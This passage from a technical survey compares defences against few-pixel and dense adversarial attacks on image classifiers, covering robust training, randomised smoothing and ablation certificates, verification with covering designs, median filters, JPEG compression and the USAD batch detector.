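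The robust convolutional networks also classify fewer ordinary photographs correctly, so these figures slightly understate how much the training helped on the images they get right. The transformer held up far better, but the comparison included no standard transformer, so the reason may be its design rather than its training. On CIFAR-10, a robust XCiT kept 8.5% at 20 pixels, only a few points more than convolutional networks with the same kind of training.

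### Does robust training force attacks to spread out?

Duhme and colleagues seem to contradict these results. When the model had undergone adversarial training, their attacks with p close to 1 had to change almost the whole image, and they concluded that this training is particularly effective against sparse attacks.

The study's attacks limited the total size of the change, not the number of pixels changed. With color values scaled from 0 to 1, a total of 12 is enough to turn four pixels from black to white, or to shift all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about one level out of 255. The count of changed pixels includes every pixel that changed at all, even if the attack would have worked without changing it. Attacks also need a higher limit to reduce a robust model's accuracy to a third, the study's target, and attacks with a higher limit tend to change more pixels.

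Duhme and colleagues also trained their models differently. They attacked three quarters of each training batch, drawing p in the ℓp norm at random between 1 and 2, whereas most of the models in the 20-pixel tests trained on ℓ∞ noise or with an ℓ2 budget. Training with p near 1 should protect better against sparse changes. As expected, Zhong and Liu's two ℓ1 models kept more accuracy than the ℓ∞ models, but both still lost most of their accuracy at 20 pixels.

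In an older experiment, Modas trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on noise of 8/255 and attacked it with SparseFool. The attack still succeeded on every image, but the median share of changed pixels rose from 1.27% to 2.44%, or from about 13 pixels to 25. The attack also took less than half the time, which Modas attributes to the flatter decision boundaries of robust models, since SparseFool treats the boundary as flat.

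The studies agree that robust training makes sparse attacks harder, but they disagree about how much. On that question, the tests with a pixel limit are more convincing, because if a search finds 20 pixels that fool the model, then 20 pixels are enough, even if another attack uses more.

### Training on few pixels, and on blocks

The 58.0% figure for the best sparse-trained model is too high. Zhong and Liu reduced the same model's accuracy to 46.7% by changing two 3-by-3 blocks, at most 18 pixels. An attacker who can change any 20 pixels could make the same changes, so the model's true robust accuracy against such an attacker is at most about 47%.

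To protect against blocks, Zhong and Liu trained separate models on each shape. The table compares them with the models trained on scattered pixels.

| Attack | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on this shape |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10**, one row | about 55% | about 77% |
| Two 3 × 3 blocks | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| One 5 × 5 block | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| **ImageNet-100**, one row | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| Two 10 × 10 blocks | 10.0% | 35.8% |
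| One 14 × 14 block | 14.6% | 39.6% |

A model therefore does best on the arrangement of changed pixels it trained on, even when other attacks change a similar number of pixels. The shape-trained models lost about five percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs from ImageNet-100 and at most two points on those from CIFAR-10.

Training against sparse attacks is also slow, because weak attacks help little and strong ones take many steps. Zhong and colleagues needed about five and a half hours on one graphics processor to train a CIFAR-10 model with TRADES and 20 attack steps per image. On ImageNet-100, the same method took 359 hours.

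Training with a single attack step would take much less computation, but the plain version gave a robust accuracy of zero. Zhong and colleagues traced part of the problem to sudden jumps in the training signal. A small change in the model can make a completely different pixel the best one to attack. They measured an average distance of 15.8 between the parameter gradients from one-step and many-step attacks when the attacks could change only one pixel, compared with less than 0.001 for the usual ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets.

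They smoothed the training in two ways. The first replaces the fixed label with a soft one, such as 90% cat and 10% dog, based on the model's own predictions. The second mixes the losses on the ordinary and attacked images:

$$J_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\, J(x) + \alpha \max_\delta J(x+\delta)$$

With α = 0.5, both losses count equally. On its own, the mixed loss raised robust accuracy at 20 pixels to only 2.6%, while soft labels raised it to 29.3%. Combining both with random noise on the training images gave 63.0% in 50 minutes, slightly above the 61.7% from the slow method. But accuracy on ordinary images was 82.5% instead of 89.8%.

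### Can few-pixel training stop dense noise?

In a linear model, protection carries over better from pixels to noise than from noise to pixels. Take a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, and let G be the sum of all absolute gradient entries. Noise of 8/255 lowers the margin by 0.031G. Repainting every pixel would lower it by 0.5G, so the best 65 of the 1,024 pixels must lower it by at least

$$\frac{65}{1024} \times 0.5\,G = 0.032\,G$$

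A linear classifier that withstands any 65 repainted pixels on this image therefore also withstands the noise. But a classifier that withstands the noise may still fail when a single pixel is repainted. If the gradient is zero at every pixel but one, repainting that pixel lowers the margin by 0.5G, about 16 times as much as the noise does.

Sparse training allows changes to 120 pixels, so by this argument it should give some protection against dense noise. But the argument holds only if the model actually withstands changes to 65 pixels, and a real network's margin is far from linear when a whole pixel changes. Zhong and Liu report results for scattered and grouped attacks on their sparse-trained models, but not for ordinary dense noise, so the prediction remains untested.

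Developers can also train against several budgets at once. The simplest way is to attack each image once per budget and train on the most damaging result, but this multiplies the computation needed for the attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) instead combined the budgets into a single attack that takes whichever step raises the loss most. With budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1, the resulting CIFAR-10 model had 47.0% accuracy when an image counted as correct only if all three attacks failed on it.

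Because the ℓ1 budget covers every four-pixel change, a model that truly withstood all attacks within the three budgets on 47% of images would also withstand any change to four pixels on those images. This guarantee would not extend to changes of 20 pixels. A natural next step would be to add a 20-pixel budget to the training, but training against sparse attacks is unstable even on its own.

### What can be proved

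A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to the image alters the model's answer, so no later attack can overturn it. The main certification methods provide different guarantees, and a proof in one norm can guarantee very little in another.

**Randomised smoothing** gives an ℓ2 radius. The classifier adds random bell-curve noise to many copies of the image and takes a vote. If σ is the noise's standard deviation and p the share of copies that receive the winning label, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

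$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In practice, p is a cautious estimate from a finite number of copies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. Repainting one mid-grey pixel has a length of at most 0.87, so the certificate covers it. Two such pixels can reach 1.22, which is too far, and so is one pixel turned from black to white, at 1.73. To cover any 20 pixels, the radius would have to be √60, or 7.7.

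In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 19% at a radius of 2.0. Only the larger radius covers every one-pixel change. By 2022, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini and colleagues had raised the figure at 0.5 to 71% by using a diffusion model to clean the noisy copies. This protects very well against slight changes to every pixel, but when only one pixel changes, a radius of 0.5 allows each of its channels to move by only 74 levels out of 255.

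**Randomised ablation** counts pixels instead. The classifier sees many copies of the image, each with only r randomly chosen pixels visible, and again takes a vote. A changed pixel can affect a copy only if it is visible there. If the attacker changes k of n pixels, the share of copies that show at least one of them is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-k}{r} \Big/ \binom{n}{r}$$

The attacker can take at most a share Δ of the votes from the winner, so the answer is safe if the winner's share exceeds ½ + Δ. If a CIFAR-10 classifier uses 75 of an image's 1,024 pixels at a time, Δ is 0.32 for five changed pixels, and a class with 82% of the votes is safe. With nine changed pixels, the class needs 99.8%. With ten, Δ exceeds ½ and this rule can't certify any image. To certify 20 changed pixels, the classifier could use no more than 34 pixels at a time, which makes recognising the object much harder.

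The size of each change doesn't matter, so the certificate covers changing a pixel from black to white as well as changing it slightly. But noise on every pixel changes every visible pixel in every copy, and the certificate then guarantees nothing.

Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced this method in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. The next table compares some certified results with the results of attacks.

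| Images | Certified result | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ablation: more than half of digits safe against 8 changed pixels | The same classifier withstood 31 pixels on the median digit |
| ImageNet | Ablation: median certificate of 16 pixels | Convolutional networks trained on noise: 10–20% robust accuracy at 20 pixels |
| ImageNet | Smoothing: 49% to 71% safe at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | Standard ResNet-50: under 5% robust accuracy at the same radius |

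On MNIST, the gap between 8 and 31 pixels could mean that the proof underestimates the classifier's robustness, that the attacks missed changes that would have worked, or both. The comparison is more striking on ImageNet, where the ablation classifier has a guarantee at 16 pixels on the median photograph, while the networks trained on dense noise fail on most photographs at 20.

**Exact checking** leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to prove that a particular image is safe. An MNIST digit has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, too many to check separately. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoVerD, a program that reduces the work by using covering designs. A covering design is a collection of larger sets, chosen so that every small set lies inside at least one of them.

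Suppose an image has seven pixels, numbered 1 to 7, and the attacker may change two. There are 21 pairs, but these seven triples contain them all: 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. If the program proves that no change to the pixels in any of these triples can flip the answer, every pair is safe. If the proof fails for a triple, the program has to split it into smaller sets and check those.

CoVerD estimates which covering will be quickest before building it, and cuts the average checking time by a factor of up to 5.1 compared with the previous method. As with *FocusBranch*, such proofs work only for small networks and a few pixels.

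### Filters and compression

The median filter, which changes an image before it reaches the classifier, is the clearest example of a defence that suits one kind of attack. It replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small window around it. Suppose a window contains the values 0.47, 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, plus a pixel that the attacker has turned white. The middle value is still 0.50, so the filter removes the white pixel.

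An attacker has to change five of the nine pixels in a median filter's 3 by 3 window to control its output. Isolated changes therefore vanish or become very small, but a 3 by 3 block of changed pixels keeps five of its nine, and a 5 by 5 block keeps all but its four corners. The filter mainly forces an attacker who changes only a few pixels to group them together.

A median filter helps much less against dense noise than against a few changed pixels. If every value in a window rises by 8/255, the median rises by the same amount. The filter mostly removes noise that flips sign from pixel to pixel, but an attacker who knows about the filter can choose noise that varies more slowly across the image.

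Shrinking the picture has a similar effect. If each new pixel is the average of a 2 by 2 square, a single repainted pixel keeps only a quarter of its change, while an attacker who shifts all four pixels by 8/255 in the same direction keeps the full change. In both cases, knowing the defence helps the dense attacker more, because they can adjust every pixel to get around it.

The 2017 study *Feature Squeezing* found the same division. Median filters worked best against few-pixel attacks, while reducing the number of colour levels worked better against small changes to many pixels. The study also compared the model's outputs for each image before and after filtering, and treated a large difference as a sign of attack. Later that year, *Adversarial Example Defenses* showed that an attacker who took the filters into account could defeat this combined defence with small changes to the image.

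The effect of JPEG compression is harder to predict. JPEG splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block to 64 frequency values, and rounds them. Turning one mid-grey pixel black changes each value in its block by about 16 levels (root mean square), while random noise of 8 levels on every pixel changes each by about 8. At quality 75, the standard rounding steps for brightness range from 5 levels for some coarse patterns to 61 for some fine ones, so rounding removes part of either change. An attacker who can change every pixel can put the noise into coarse patterns that survive rounding, but a change to a single pixel always spreads over many frequencies. Most of Zhao and colleagues' dense attacks on commercial models still worked after compression, though few worked after a diffusion model rebuilt the picture.

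### Detectors

Detectors that look at one picture at a time can miss attacks that stop close to the boundary, such as DeepFool. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test a batch of pictures instead. They compare the batch with a collection of clean images, using the features from one of the classifier's last layers. The first of two measures is how widely the features spread:

$$V = \text{average of } \ell(f, f) - \text{average of } \ell(f, f')$$

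Here ℓ is a similarity score, f is one image's features, and f′ is another's. If every image has a similarity of 1 to itself and the average similarity between different images is 0.7, V is 0.3. A batch with a very different V is suspicious. The second measure records how each image's features vary when random noise is added, because noise often affects attacked images differently from clean ones.

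USAD combines the two measures into one score. To set the threshold, it repeatedly mixes the clean collection with the new batch, splits them at random, and recalculates the score. It raises an alarm if the real score is higher than 95% of the scores from these random splits, which keeps false alarms at about 5%.

The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 batches that USAD flagged.

| Images in the batch | Batches flagged |
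|---|---|
| 10 images with dense noise of 4/255 | 100% |
| 10 images, attacker knows the detector | 82% |
| 20 images, attacker knows the detector | 99.8% |
| 50 images, 20 of them attacked | 90% |
| 50 images, 10 of them attacked | 35% |
| 50 clean images | 4% |
| Images with 10, 20, 50 or 100 changed pixels | 100% |

USAD therefore detects both dense and few-pixel attacks, even though they look different. The spread of the features alone was enough to detect nearly all the few-pixel batches, which suggests that both kinds of attack disturb the classifier's later layers in a similar way. Very slight noise is harder to detect, and at 1/255 USAD flagged about 80% of batches of 50.

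An attacker can avoid much of this detection by sending only a few altered images among many clean ones. Combining the measures can also hide a useful signal. When ten of the 50 images in a batch were attacked, the spread measure alone detected 78% of batches, more than twice as many as the combined score. A harmless change in the kind of pictures people submit may also trigger an alarm.

When the attacker knew the detector, the attack lowered USAD's score while still pushing the classifier towards a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues tested this only with dense noise. An attacker limited to ten pixels would have far fewer values to adjust for both goals, so evasion might be harder, but USAD's perfect detection of few-pixel attacks was measured against attackers who weren't trying to evade it.
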